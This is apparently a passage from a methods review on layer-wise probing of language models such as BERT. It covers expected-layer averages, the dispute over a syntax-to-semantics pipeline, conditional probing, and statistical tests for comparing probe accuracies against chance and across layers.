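| Total | | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The expected layer is 0.47/0.25, or 1.88.

Chance normalisation does not change the expected layer, because it divides every gain by 1 − c, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The same holds for error reduction against any fixed baseline, but not when the baseline varies with depth, as it does when researchers subtract each layer's control-task score. Because c cancels, researchers can compare expected layers between tasks with different numbers of classes without choosing a definition of chance. Ceilings, surface cues and coarse labels still affect the shape of the profile.

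The negative gain gives layer 3 a weight of −0.08 in the average, so the weights are not a probability distribution. If the score had stayed at 0.80 at layer 3 and then risen to 0.85, the expected layer would be 1.80. The dip raises it to 1.88 because the probe loses two points at layer 3 and regains them at layer 4, where they are multiplied by a larger layer number.

A fall at the end has a much larger effect. If the scores are 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.78, the total gain is 0.18 and the expected layer is 0.67. If the last score had stayed at 0.85, it would be 1.60. An expected layer of 0.67 is lower than that of any task whose gains are all positive, even though this task kept improving up to layer 3. Rearranging the formula explains why:

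expected layer = Σ (S_L − S_ℓ) / (S_L − S_0), for ℓ from 0 to L − 1.

The last score appears in every term, which matters because Tenney and colleagues saw scores drop in the last one or two layers. The denominator also makes the average unstable when the last probe is barely better than the embedding probe.

### The dispute over the pipeline

Niu and colleagues, whose reanalysis of peak layers found little order between syntactic and semantic tasks, also correlated each of these averages with the eight tasks' positions in the pipeline. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity (p = 0.44), so the expected layer supports the claimed order more strongly.

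Part of this gap comes from proto-roles and relations, two tasks that Tenney and colleagues did not place in their order. Numbering the tasks from 1 to 8 with these two last reproduces one of Niu and colleagues' other correlations from the rank coefficients they publish for each task. Tenney and colleagues found nearly uniform weights for both tasks. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 have a centre of gravity of 12, wherever the information is, so these tasks get middling values at the end of the order and weaken the correlation. Leaving them out would probably raise it. This argument defends the order but not the centre of gravity, which gives a layer number even when the weights favour no layer.

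The high correlation for the expected layer also has a weakness, because Niu and colleagues found that the order correlates almost as strongly (−0.869) with how unevenly the gains are distributed over layers. Gains are more evenly spread for tasks late in the pipeline. A task with equal gains at all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, while a task that gains mostly in the first few layers has a low one. A high expected layer can therefore mean that the gains are spread out rather than late. For every task, the largest gain is in the first four layers, and for six of the eight it is at layer 1. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread.

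The scores support the weaker claim that performance on semantic tasks keeps improving for longer as layers are added, but they do not show that BERT finishes one stage before it begins the next.

Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers at all, because the numbers are ordinal. Layer 8 comes after layer 4, but it is not necessarily twice as far along in the processing. They call the expected layer a "layer torque", since a small gain far from the bottom can count as much as a large one near it. Suppose one task gains everything at layer 6, and another gains half at layer 1 and half at layer 10. The tasks' expected layers are 6 and 5.5. If the square of the layer number were a better measure of depth, the averages would be 36 and 50.5, which reverses the order.

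This objection does not apply to every comparison. If one task has reached at least as large a share of its total gain as another at every layer, its average depth cannot be higher, however the layers are spaced. Researchers can check this by plotting the cumulative shares. Niu and colleagues also tried a measure that uses only order. For each task, they ranked the gains by size and calculated Kendall's τ between these ranks and depth, so τ is high when gains shrink steadily from layer to layer. It fell from 0.659 for parts of speech to 0.261 for relations, and its correlation with pipeline order was −0.793 (p = 0.02). A weaker version of the trend therefore appears even without treating layer numbers as distances. The tasks do not follow the pipeline order exactly, since coreference (0.428) has a higher τ than phrase types (0.413).

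The remaining objection from Niu and colleagues concerns drops in score from one layer to the next. A cumulative probe has access to everything the previous one had, so it should not do worse, yet drops are common. Tenney and colleagues attribute them to overfitting to distracting features in the new layer. Niu and colleagues reply that the scores then mix what BERT encodes with how well the probe generalises, and that these are hard to separate. They are right that the formula cannot separate them, but researchers can measure the size of the problem by training the probes several times and checking whether the drops recur.

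### Context length

Tasks also differ in how much of the sentence a probe needs. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, define context length as the distance between the first and last word that a label concerns. For a named entity this is the length of the name, and for a dependency it is the distance between the two words. They reproduced Tenney and colleagues' BERT-base results for seven of the tasks, leaving out parts of speech, then calculated the expected layer separately for items of different lengths. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer items.

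This can reverse the order of two tasks, as in the following invented case.

| Task | Expected layer, short items | Expected layer, long items | Share of short items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 5 | 10% | 4.8 |
| Named entities | 4 | 6 | 90% | 4.2 |

Dependencies come earlier at each length but later overall, because most of the dependency items are long. The overall figures are exact if short and long items have the same total gain. Otherwise, the group with the larger gain has more weight. If both datasets were half short and half long items, the values would be 4 for dependencies and 5 for the other task.

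Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range, but a higher one when all the dependencies spanned nine or more words and all the names spanned three to five. By allowing any mix of lengths for each task, they could produce 196 of the 5,040 conceivable rankings of the seven tasks. Many of these mixes are extreme, so 196 is a measure of how far the choice of data could change the ranking, not of how much typical datasets differ. No mix produces most of the conceivable rankings. For example, semantic roles and coreference had clearly different expected layers.

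They propose two remedies. Researchers can plot the expected layer for each length range, or give both tasks the same distribution of lengths before comparing them. With the distribution of task 1 imposed on both tasks, the difference is

Σ P(c | task 1) · (E[layer | c, task 2] − E[layer | c, task 1]),

where the sum runs over the length ranges c. For one pair of tasks, this made the difference more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers. The original difference must have been only about 0.025 layers, so the change in layers is more informative than the ratio. For another pair, the difference shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers.

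Context length explains only part of the differences between tasks, and it can be part of the task itself. If coreference usually links distant words, for example, long context is part of what defines the task. Comparisons with and without matched context lengths are therefore both valid. The matched comparison shows whether the type of task matters beyond length, while the unmatched one shows where BERT resolves the examples that occur in the dataset.

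### Gains over a reference layer

An average over depth gives one number per task. To see what each layer contributes, researchers often subtract the embedding layer's score from the score at layer ℓ. This difference can underestimate what a layer has gained from context if the layer has also lost information about the word's identity. In an extreme case, a layer could encode part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as whether "walk" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Most words are unambiguous, so the layer would score below the embeddings despite the new information.

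Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both. They train one probe on the embedding joined to the layer's activations, and another on the embedding joined to a vector of zeros. If [x; y] stands for two vectors joined end to end, B for the embedding and R for the layer's activations, the conditional score is

score([B; R]) − score([B; 0]).

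The layer is no longer penalized for lacking information that the embedding already provides. When the score is cross-entropy, the difference estimates how much usable information the layer adds for the chosen family of probes.

They used the method to test Hewitt and Liang's explanation of why ELMo's first layer beats its second on parts of speech, which is that words are easier to identify from the first layer. With plain subtraction, linear probes gained 0.20 bits at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2. With the conditional score, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20. Conditioning halved layer 1's lead, so word identity explains only part of it. For dependency labels, the lead shrank from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but only the part already available from the embeddings faded. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning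 did not change the trend.

In theory, the conditional score cannot be lower than the plain difference, because the probe could ignore the embedding. On sentiment, however, ELMo's first layer scored 0.17 bits with conditioning and 0.18 without. The gap may only be rounding or noise, but joining two layers doubles the number of inputs, which makes overfitting more likely on small datasets. Padding the baseline with zeros gives both probes the same number of weights, but the weights on the zeros don't affect the baseline's predictions.

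### Gains over the previous layer

A layer can score far above the embeddings without adding anything, by passing on what it received. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that a task's place in a pipeline is where the information first appears, not where most of it is available. They therefore compare each layer with the one before it. If a(ℓ) is the accuracy of a probe on layer ℓ, and a(ℓ, m) that of a probe on layers ℓ and m joined together, there are four measures:

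| | Gain over layer 0 | Gain over the previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | a(ℓ) − a(0) | a(ℓ) − a(ℓ−1) |
| Joined layers | a(ℓ, 0) − a(0) | a(ℓ, ℓ−1) − a(ℓ−1) |

To compare tasks with different overall accuracies, they also calculate each layer's share of the total gain. They set negative gains to zero, then divide each gain by the sum of the gains. If the five scores in the worked example came from separate probes at each layer, the shares would be 56%, 19%, 0% and 26%. A fixed chance level cancels out, as it does for the expected layer.

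Kunz and Kuhlmann tested these measures on seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. They drew 1,000 sentences per language, used a probe with one small hidden layer, and averaged accuracy over ten random seeds. They compared two pairs of tasks, expecting one task in each pair to need deeper layers. The first pair was labelling the part of speech of words used in their most frequent part of speech, and of words used in a less frequent one. The second was finding the word that a word depends on (its parent), and the parent's parent (its grandparent).

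The table gives averages over the seven models. The last row uses gains from joined layers.

| | Usual tag | Unusual tag | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with the largest gain over layer 0, separate | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Layer with the largest gain over layer 0, joined | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Layer with the largest gain over the previous layer, separate | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
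| Layer with the largest gain over the previous layer, joined | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of total gain from layers 1 to 3 | 76% | 77% | 67% | 61% |

For most tasks, the gain over layer 0 peaks around the middle of the network. The gain over the previous layer is almost always largest in one of the first three layers, which together contribute 61 to 77% of the total gain. The middle layers therefore hold the most usable information but add little of it. The gains that Tenney and colleagues report for BERT-large show the same pattern. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features that help most with these tasks may be quite shallow, since the first access to any context brings the largest benefit.

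When measured against layer 0, accuracy gains peak later for unusual tags than for usual ones, as expected, but when measured against the previous layer, they peak earlier. An unusual tag cannot be guessed from the word alone, so accuracy on it rises a great deal at the first layer with context. Accuracy on usual tags starts high and has little room to improve.

The order also varies between models. By layer 3, unusual tags had achieved a larger share of their gain than usual tags in German, Finnish and Swedish, and the reverse was true in the other four languages. The parent task was ahead of the grandparent task in five of the seven languages. The first three layers accounted for 27% of the parent task's gain in Hebrew and 79% in Czech, the lowest and highest shares. Kunz and Kuhlmann do not attribute these differences to the languages, because the models also differ in their training data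 and some training details. Still, a result from English BERT alone may not hold for another model of the same size.

Setting negative gains to zero also biases the shares, because it removes downward noise but keeps upward noise. If accuracy is flat after layer 3 and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the nine later layers will on average contribute about 2.5 points of spurious gain. This would hardly matter for a task that gains 25 points in total, but for a task that really gains 5, it would be a third of the measured total. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise but does not remove the bias. Kunz and Kuhlmann also point out that the shares ignore information that later layers lose.

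Joining each layer to its predecessor changed the early shares only slightly, by an average of 5.6 percentage points for tags and 3.9 for parents and grandparents. Researchers can therefore learn nearly the same thing from an ordinary layer profile if they look at its slope as well as its peak.

### Later uses

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, used a centre of gravity to study where language models memorise wrong labels. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models on twelve classification tasks after changing 15% of the training labels, and calculated

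Σ α_i·i, for i from 1 to 12,

where the weights α_i add up to 1 and reflect how much layer i matters for memorisation. For probing, the weights were the gains in F1 from one layer to the next, with probes trained to tell relabelled examples from unchanged ones. Dankers and Titov also derived weights from gradients and from two interventions, which replaced layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels or retrained them on clean data.

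They tested the methods on a case where the answer was known, which is rare in this literature. They allowed the task with wrong labels to change only two layers, then checked whether each method ranked one of those layers highest. The two interventions almost always did. Gains in probe score did so just over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A gain in probe score is therefore useful evidence of where a change happened, but on its own it often points to the wrong layer.

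In the main experiment, where all layers could change, the centres of gravity lay close to the middle of the network. Equal weights over layers 1 to 12 would give 6.5, so a value near the middle does not show that memorisation happens in the middle layers. Dankers and Titov conclude that memorisation is spread over many layers, and use the averages mainly to rank tasks. With the retraining method, these rankings were similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. Probing gave more weight to deeper layers than the interventions did.

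*Derivational Probing* (2025) computes the expected layer for parts of a sentence's structure. Its probes reconstruct the grammatical tree from cumulative mixtures of BERT's layers, and the score is the share of links recovered correctly. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, links inside phrases such as the subject had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. The paper interprets this as BERT building the sentence's structure from the bottom up. Links to the main verb often span more words than links inside a noun phrase, however, so context length could also explain the difference. The average score over five random seeds did not fall in the later layers, which suggests that the drops Niu and colleagues criticise are not inevitable with cumulative probes.

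Several papers from 2026 interpret learned layer weights directly. *HydraQE* (2026), a system that rates speech translations, gives most weight to layers 16 to 24 of its underlying model and almost none to the lowest and highest. The paper takes this as a sign that the system relies on layers that encode meaning. Such readings depend on the size of each layer's activations and on the formula used to calculate the weights, so changing the formula can move the centre of gravity even if the network stays the same. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual formula, softmax, tends to spread the weights widely when the probe has a hidden layer. For that probe, it therefore uses sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero.

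It helps to compare the weights with single-layer scores. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) did this for Llama 3 models on two ranking tasks. For finding stories with parallel plots, the weights were fairly even with a gradual rise, and every layer scored between 0.33 and 0.35 in mean average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 1). For finding parallel phrasing in sermons, the weights rose sharply around layer 9, close to where single layers peaked at 0.93 to 0.94. The weights and layer scores agree on where the signal is readable, but a baseline that used only the distance between two phrases scored 0.98, so both may be tracking position in the text instead of style.

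*Shared Doubt* (2026) tests learned weights more directly, on probes that estimate a language model's confidence in several languages. The weights varied more between random seeds than between training languages, and a probe with equal weights on all layers performed about as well. However, when the paper removed layers one at a time from the learned mixture or scrambled their activations, layers with larger weights tended to matter more. The equal-weight probe depended on the same layers, even though its weights would put the centre of gravity at the middle of the network.

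## Sampling error, random seeds and tests against chance

A layer profile looks exact, but its scores would change if researchers repeated the experiment. The variation comes from at least four places:

- **Test set:** a probe that would be right on 80% of an unlimited supply of items scores between 0.775 and 0.825 on about 95% of test sets with 1,000 items.
- **Split:** dividing the data differently changes which items the probe learns from.
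- **Probe training:** different starting weights can lead to different final weights.
- **Network training:** the same architecture, trained again with another random seed, may make a property readable at a different layer.

If researchers retrain a probe with several seeds on the same network, split and test set, the error bar covers only variation from the probe's training. A linear probe trained by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so every seed should produce the same scores, and the error bar would be close to zero even with 50 test items.

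Rahul and colleagues fixed every seed at 42 and reported the standard deviation over five folds (the parts that take turns as the test set). That standard deviation reflects differences in test items and training data, but not in the probe's starting weights or the network. It is also not the standard error of the mean score, which is the typical distance between a measured mean and its long-run value. Dividing by √5 would give the standard error if the folds were independent, but they are not, because any two training sets share three quarters of their items.

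Cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set, is much less reliable on small datasets. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) finds that in small samples, cross-validated accuracy has large error bars as an estimate of accuracy on new data. Using more folds does not solve the problem. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, a review of methods for predicting from brain recordings, finds that leaving out one item at a time, which uses the most folds possible, gives unstable and biased estimates.

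### One GRU in four

Jiang's four copies of each network show how much scores vary between network seeds. On Parity, the GRU's normalised score at the first layer is 0.428 ± 0.381 (mean and standard deviation). One copy scored 1.0 and the others no more than 0.25, so none was close to the mean. The high-scoring copy's gate apparently computes parity directly from the embedding. The usual 95% interval for a mean of four values would run from −0.18 to 1.03, and its upper end is above the highest possible score.

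Two layers later, the score is 0.819 ± 0.362. Since no score can exceed 1, the mean and standard deviation can both be this high only if three copies scored about 1.0 and the fourth, now a low outlier, scored about 0.28.

An outlier can also hide a consistent difference. The LSTM scored 0.100 ± 0.010 at the first layer, so all four GRUs scored higher than all four LSTMs. Welch's t-test, which Jiang uses elsewhere to compare independently trained networks, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.09 here because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. A test based on ranks gives 1/70, or 0.014, since only one of the 70 ways to divide eight values into two groups of four puts the four highest in the GRU group. (Neither p-value is in Jiang's paper.)

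### The binomial threshold

Suppose a probe has learned nothing and guesses each item independently, with probability c of being correct. The number of correct answers out of n follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the accuracy is √(c(1 − c)/n). With 200 items in two balanced classes, this is 0.035. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an accuracy of about 0.558, which is 1.645 standard errors above chance. The exact binomial threshold is slightly higher, at 113 correct answers (0.565), because guessing yields 112 or more with probability 0.052.

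The method is well known in brain decoding, where experiments often have few trials. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, trained classifiers on random noise and found accuracies of 70% or higher on small two-class datasets. Some of their published binomial thresholds appear below. The normalised scores in brackets are calculated from their figures with c = 1/K.

| Items | Two classes | Four classes | Eight classes |
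|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% (0.40) | 40.0% (0.20) | 25.0% (0.14) |
| 100 | 58.0% (0.16) | 32.0% (0.09) | 18.0% (0.06) |
| 200 | 56.0% (0.12) | 30.0% (0.07) | 16.5% (0.05) |

With 200 items, a normalised score of 0.10 is within the range expected from guessing if there are two classes, but well above it if there are eight. Equal normalised scores can therefore provide very different amounts of evidence that a probe has found anything.

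To be significant, a score has to exceed the value in the table. For 200 items, the table gives 56.0%, or 112 correct, which just misses the 5% level. For 40 items, two classes and a significance level of 0.001, the paper gives a threshold of 70% in the text but 75% in the table. The binomial formula gives 75%.

Kontras and colleagues apply a significance threshold to their linear probes on EEG models. For each dataset, they find the lowest accuracy that guessing would reach less than 5% of the time, then rescale it so that chance is 50%. Many probes scored above 50% but below the threshold, and a reader without it might take these scores as weak evidence of a signal.

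Kontras and colleagues apply this calculation to balanced accuracy, but balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy only when every class has the same number of test items. For 90 singular and 10 plural sentences, a probe that guesses each label with equal probability has a standard error of 0.083 in balanced accuracy, because recall on only ten plurals is noisy. This raises the 5% threshold to about 0.64, compared with 0.58 for 100 balanced items. Kontras and colleagues also compare 11 models on 17 datasets. If none of the 187 combinations contained signal, about nine would still pass a 5% test.

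A test against chance has to use the number of items on which the score was computed. *A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding*, an EEG study with three balanced classes, requires 115 correct answers out of 300, or 38.3%, to exceed chance. It warns against applying this threshold to single folds of about 60 trials. For 60 trials, the threshold would be 27 correct answers, or 45%. Repeating the cross-validation with new splits does not increase the number of items, because it reuses the same 300 trials.

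A result can also be significant and unimportant. With 80,000 independent items in two balanced classes, an accuracy of 0.503 passes the 5% test.

### The best of 24 layers

If 24 layers are independent and none contains a signal, testing each separately at the 5% level gives a 71% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁴). With 200 balanced two-class items, the highest accuracy among the 24 layers would average about 0.57, which is above the single-layer significance threshold of 0.558.

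The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 24 layers, each layer is tested at 0.05/24, or 0.0021, which raises the accuracy threshold to about 0.601 (121 correct answers, rounding up to a whole item). Jiang uses Holm's version for eight tests of deleted probe directions. For 24 layers, it would compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Holm's version controls the overall error rate equally well and never detects fewer effects than Bonferroni's.

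Scores from real layers are correlated, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and researchers usually test them on the same items. A test set that happens to favour one layer therefore tends to favour the next, which leaves less room for one layer to stand out by luck. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.75, the best score would average 0.534 instead of 0.57. With identical layers, it would average 0.50. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.601 remains valid for correlated layers but is stricter than necessary, so it can miss weak signals.

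### Permutation tests

A permutation test trains and scores the probe on shuffled labels many times, which gives a distribution of chance scores instead of a single baseline. If N shuffles produce b scores at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1). The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value is never 0.

The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 99 shuffles, it cannot fall below 0.01. A Bonferroni correction for 24 layers needs at least 479 shuffles, because it lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/24, or 1/480.

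Researchers can correct for the choice of layer by shuffling the labels many times, applying each shuffle at every layer, and recording only the highest score from each shuffle. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold for the best layer's score on the real labels. This method doesn't assume that the layers are independent, because the maxima from shared shuffles reflect the correlation between them.

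Sources disagree on when a binomial test is good enough. *MVPA 7*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, recommends it for results without cross-validation and a permutation test for results with it. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* uses the binomial threshold with at least 100 trials per person, and gives that as the number at which results are comparable to those of permutation testing. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* uses the binomial test because permutation testing takes a lot of computation. In layer-wise probing, 1,000 shuffles of a five-fold procedure at 24 layers require training 120,000 probes.

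For cross-validated probes, NIMH has the better argument. The binomial formula assumes that each answer is independent and has a known chance of being right, and cross-validation can violate both assumptions. Suppose a dataset has 50 singular and 50 plural sentences, and the researcher holds out one at a time. The held-out sentence always belongs to the class that is now rarer in the training data, so a probe that has learned only to predict the most common class scores 0% instead of 50%. A permutation test puts shuffled labels through the same procedure, so its distribution includes this bias. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, examine below-chance accuracies in real analyses, where small samples and weak effects are typical.

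Permutation tests also work for scores with no simple formula, such as macro-F1, but the shuffle must preserve the structure of the data. For example, if all recordings from one speaker have the same label, researchers should shuffle labels between speakers rather than between recordings. For a single held-out test set with independent items and balanced classes, the binomial test gives nearly the same result with almost no computation.

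### The standard error of a normalised score

Normalising an accuracy a against a fixed chance level c multiplies its standard error by 1/(1 − c). For the earlier two-class and eleven-class probes, with 1,000 test items each, the results are:

| | Two classes | Eleven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Standard error of the accuracy | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Normalised score | 0.60 | 0.56 |
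| Standard error of the normalised score | 0.025 | 0.017 |

Normalisation makes the standard error of the eleven-class accuracy the smaller of the two, although it was the larger before. The normalised scores differ by 0.04, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.025² + 0.017²), or about 0.03, if the test sets are independent. The difference is therefore too small relative to its standard error to show that the probe recovers the two-class property more completely.

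Normalisation does not affect significance within one task, because it multiplies differences and their standard errors by the same factor. However, the normalised score can be very imprecise when labels are skewed. With c fixed at 0.90 and 1,000 test items, the probe with 0.92 accuracy has a normalised score of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.086.

Often c is itself an estimate, for example from a probe trained on shuffled labels. If its error is independent of the error in a, the standard error of the normalised score s is approximately

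√(SE_a² + (1 − s)²·SE_c²) / (1 − c),

where SE_a and SE_c are the standard errors of a and c. For the two-class probe, a single shuffled-label run on 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.016, which raises the standard error of the normalised score from 0.025 to 0.028. Averaging 20 independent runs brings it back to about 0.025. The error in c matters most for weak probes, because its weight, 1 − s, is close to 1 when the score is near chance.

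The formula does not apply when c is the accuracy of a constant answer on the same test items, since a and c then vary together. Researchers can use a bootstrap instead. They draw items at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, and recalculate a, c and the normalised score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives a 95% confidence interval.

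### Two layers, same items

Suppose probes on two layers have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.82 on the same 1,000 items. If we treat the scores as independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.018, so a difference of 0.02 looks like noise. However, most items are probably easy for both probes or hard for both, and those items don't help show which layer is better.

McNemar's test uses only the items on which the two probes disagree. If only the first probe is right on 20 items and only the second is right on 40, they disagree on 60. Sixty fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. If two probes with the same accuracies made unrelated errors, they would disagree on about 308 items, split 144 to 164, and the p-value would be 0.28. Readers therefore cannot work out the test result from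 the accuracies in a published layer profile.

Rahul and colleagues used the same slices and folds at all 49 depths, so their predictions allow this kind of paired comparison. But slices from one speaker are not independent, so a safer test would calculate the difference between two layers for each speaker, then repeatedly flip the signs of those differences at random to see how often their average is at least as large as the observed one.

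Researchers can also pair results by dataset. Kontras and colleagues did this when they filtered out signals that may come from eye movements. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, to compare each model's scores with and without the filter on the same motor-imagery datasets. Filtering significantly reduced the scores for most EEG models, even though the datasets vary widely in difficulty.

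### Speakers and base questions

Related items, such as those that share a speaker or a question, should all go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe can match a test item to a speaker or question in its training data and reuse the label. Rahul and colleagues used different speakers for training and testing in every task except speaker identification, where a probe can only identify speakers from its training data. The high accuracy on that task therefore applies only to those speakers.

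Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step of a language model's written reasoning, let the model continue, and trained probes to predict whether it ignored the error, corrected it or followed it. One question could produce up to 15 continuations, so they kept all continuations of a question in the same fold. Splitting without regard to questions changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, so leakage was small in this case.

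Their labels mattered far more. They first labelled the continuations with keyword rules, and the probes reached 99.9% accuracy. When they relabelled the ambiguous cases with a language model and retrained the same kind of probe on the same activations, accuracy fell to 75.0%. The keyword labels had partly tracked how the step was corrupted, which error bars over seeds, folds or test items would not have revealed.

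Keeping groups together prevents leakage but does not make the items within a group independent. If each group has m items and correctness has a within-group correlation of ρ, n items carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 200 recordings from 20 speakers carry about as much information as 71 independent recordings. The accuracy needed to beat chance at the 5% level with two balanced classes then rises from 0.558 to about 0.60.

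### How much data a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 6,000 items per layer to detect a gap between accuracies of 0.80 and 0.82 with a power of 0.8, if the layers have separate test sets. If the layers share a test set and their probes disagree on 6% of the items, as in the first example of McNemar's test, about 1,200 items are enough.

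*On the data requirements of probing* offers a method for planning such comparisons. It uses results on an existing dataset to estimate how many more samples researchers would need to reproduce a difference reliably. The estimate adapts a generalisation bound, a theoretical limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. In the comparisons the paper tested, the recommended sample sizes always gave statistical power above 0.8.

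The size of the training set can also affect results. Jia and Mu's results with 2,000 examples were within 3 percentage points of those with 5,000. That is close enough to show that a probe is far above chance, but may be too imprecise for comparing neighbouring layers, which often differ by less than 3 points.

*Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that testing a classifier's accuracy against chance can have less power to detect a difference than a test designed to compare two populations. Researchers who only want to know whether activations differ between two classes may therefore do better with such a test than with a probe. The test does not measure how many labels a probe would get right, so it cannot replace the scores in a layer profile.

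## What a publication should report

Readers can check or recalculate a normalised score only if the publication reports the numbers used to calculate it. Seven papers from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how far current publications allow this, but they are a small sample and not a survey, so they cannot show how common each reporting practice is.

Five of the papers appear in the table below, including four from earlier sections. The fifth, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), probes an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The other two papers give the details of their probing set-up in appendices. Batra and colleagues score each dataset by its own metric, and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) uses accuracy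 for properties of text and R² for features of speech.

| | Metric | Chance level | Other baseline | Data | Seeds or folds | Choice of layer | Results for all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul and colleagues | Macro-F1; accuracy for speaker identity; R² for numbers | Majority answer; shuffled labels at every layer | Embedding layer | Up to 80,000 slices, or 4,620 utterances | 5 folds | Highest of 49 | Figures |
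| Bush and colleagues | Macro-F1; precision, recall and F1 by class | Not given | Same probe on the raw board | 25,700 test moves | 5 probe seeds | None, all three shown | Tables |
| Aduah and Meyer | Selectivity, F1 gain or accuracy, depending on task | Not given | Control task or untrained network | Test size not given | Not given | Best layer, number not given | Figures |
| Jia and Mu | Accuracy, AUROC | Majority answer in the text, 1/K in the figure | Answer scores read through the model's output layer | 2,000 continuations | 5 folds | Highest of 42 | Figure; table in supplement |
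| McGovern and colleagues | Three ranking scores | Not in the main text | Cosine similarity; distance in the text | 872 stories for one of two tasks | 5 folds | Mixture of all layers, and single layers | Figure |

All five papers name their metrics and compare the probes with something stronger than blind guessing. Their reporting is weakest on label frequencies. Jia and Mu give the share of the most common class as 67%, but their figure caption lists chance as 33%. Their best three-class probe has an accuracy of 75.3%, which is 8.1 points above always choosing the most common class. Its normalised score is 0.63 if the baseline is the caption's 33% and 0.25 if it is the majority rate.

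Aduah and Meyer list their best results for three tasks in one table, using three different measures. For AfroXLMR-large on Swahili, the entries are 21.82 for parts of speech (selectivity), 78.41 for names (F1 gain over an untrained network) and 84.24 for news topics (raw accuracy). A selectivity of 22 points could come from accuracies of 95% and 73%, an error reduction of 0.81, or from 80% and 58%, an error reduction of 0.52. To tell such cases apart, readers have to estimate the raw scores by eye from figures in the appendix.

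The chance level is hardest to work out for ranking scores. When McGovern and colleagues tested probes on finding stories with parallel plots, the best one had a mean average precision of 0.35. A random order's score depends on how many of the candidate stories are correct, but the main text gives the numbers of correct and incorrect candidates only as "X" and "Y". With one correct story among 20, a random order averages 0.18, and with five it averages 0.35. The probe's score could therefore be no better than chance. This is more plausible because two small Llama models, prompted to rate 20 candidates, also scored 0.35 and put the correct story of a pair first in only 45 to 49% of cases.

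### An audio model and a planning agent

Rahul and colleagues give enough detail for others to repeat most of their study of Gemma-4-12B. They report the model revision, the software versions, and the probe's learning rate, number of training steps and penalty on large weights. For every task, they list the peak layer and its score, the standard deviation over folds, the majority baseline and the range of layers within 5% of the peak. Voicing peaks at layer 7, but the range runs from layer 2 to layer 13, so readers can see that the peak is not a precise location.

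They also print each score's margin over the majority baseline (the score minus the baseline). The margin is 0.64 for phones and 0.58 for the speaker's gender, although the gender probe is almost perfect, with a macro-F1 of 0.998. The gender baseline is 0.41, so that margin could not have exceeded 0.59. Because the table includes the raw scores and baselines, readers can divide each margin by its maximum possible value, which gives 0.65 for phones and 0.996 for gender.

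Readers can also calculate the label balance of the two-class tasks from the baselines. If a share p of the items belongs to the larger class, a classifier that always predicts that class has a macro-F1 of p/(1 + p). The gender baseline therefore implies that 71% of the utterances have the more common label, and the word-onset baseline of 0.47 implies 89%. Readers cannot calculate the frequencies of the 57 phones this way, so they would need a list.

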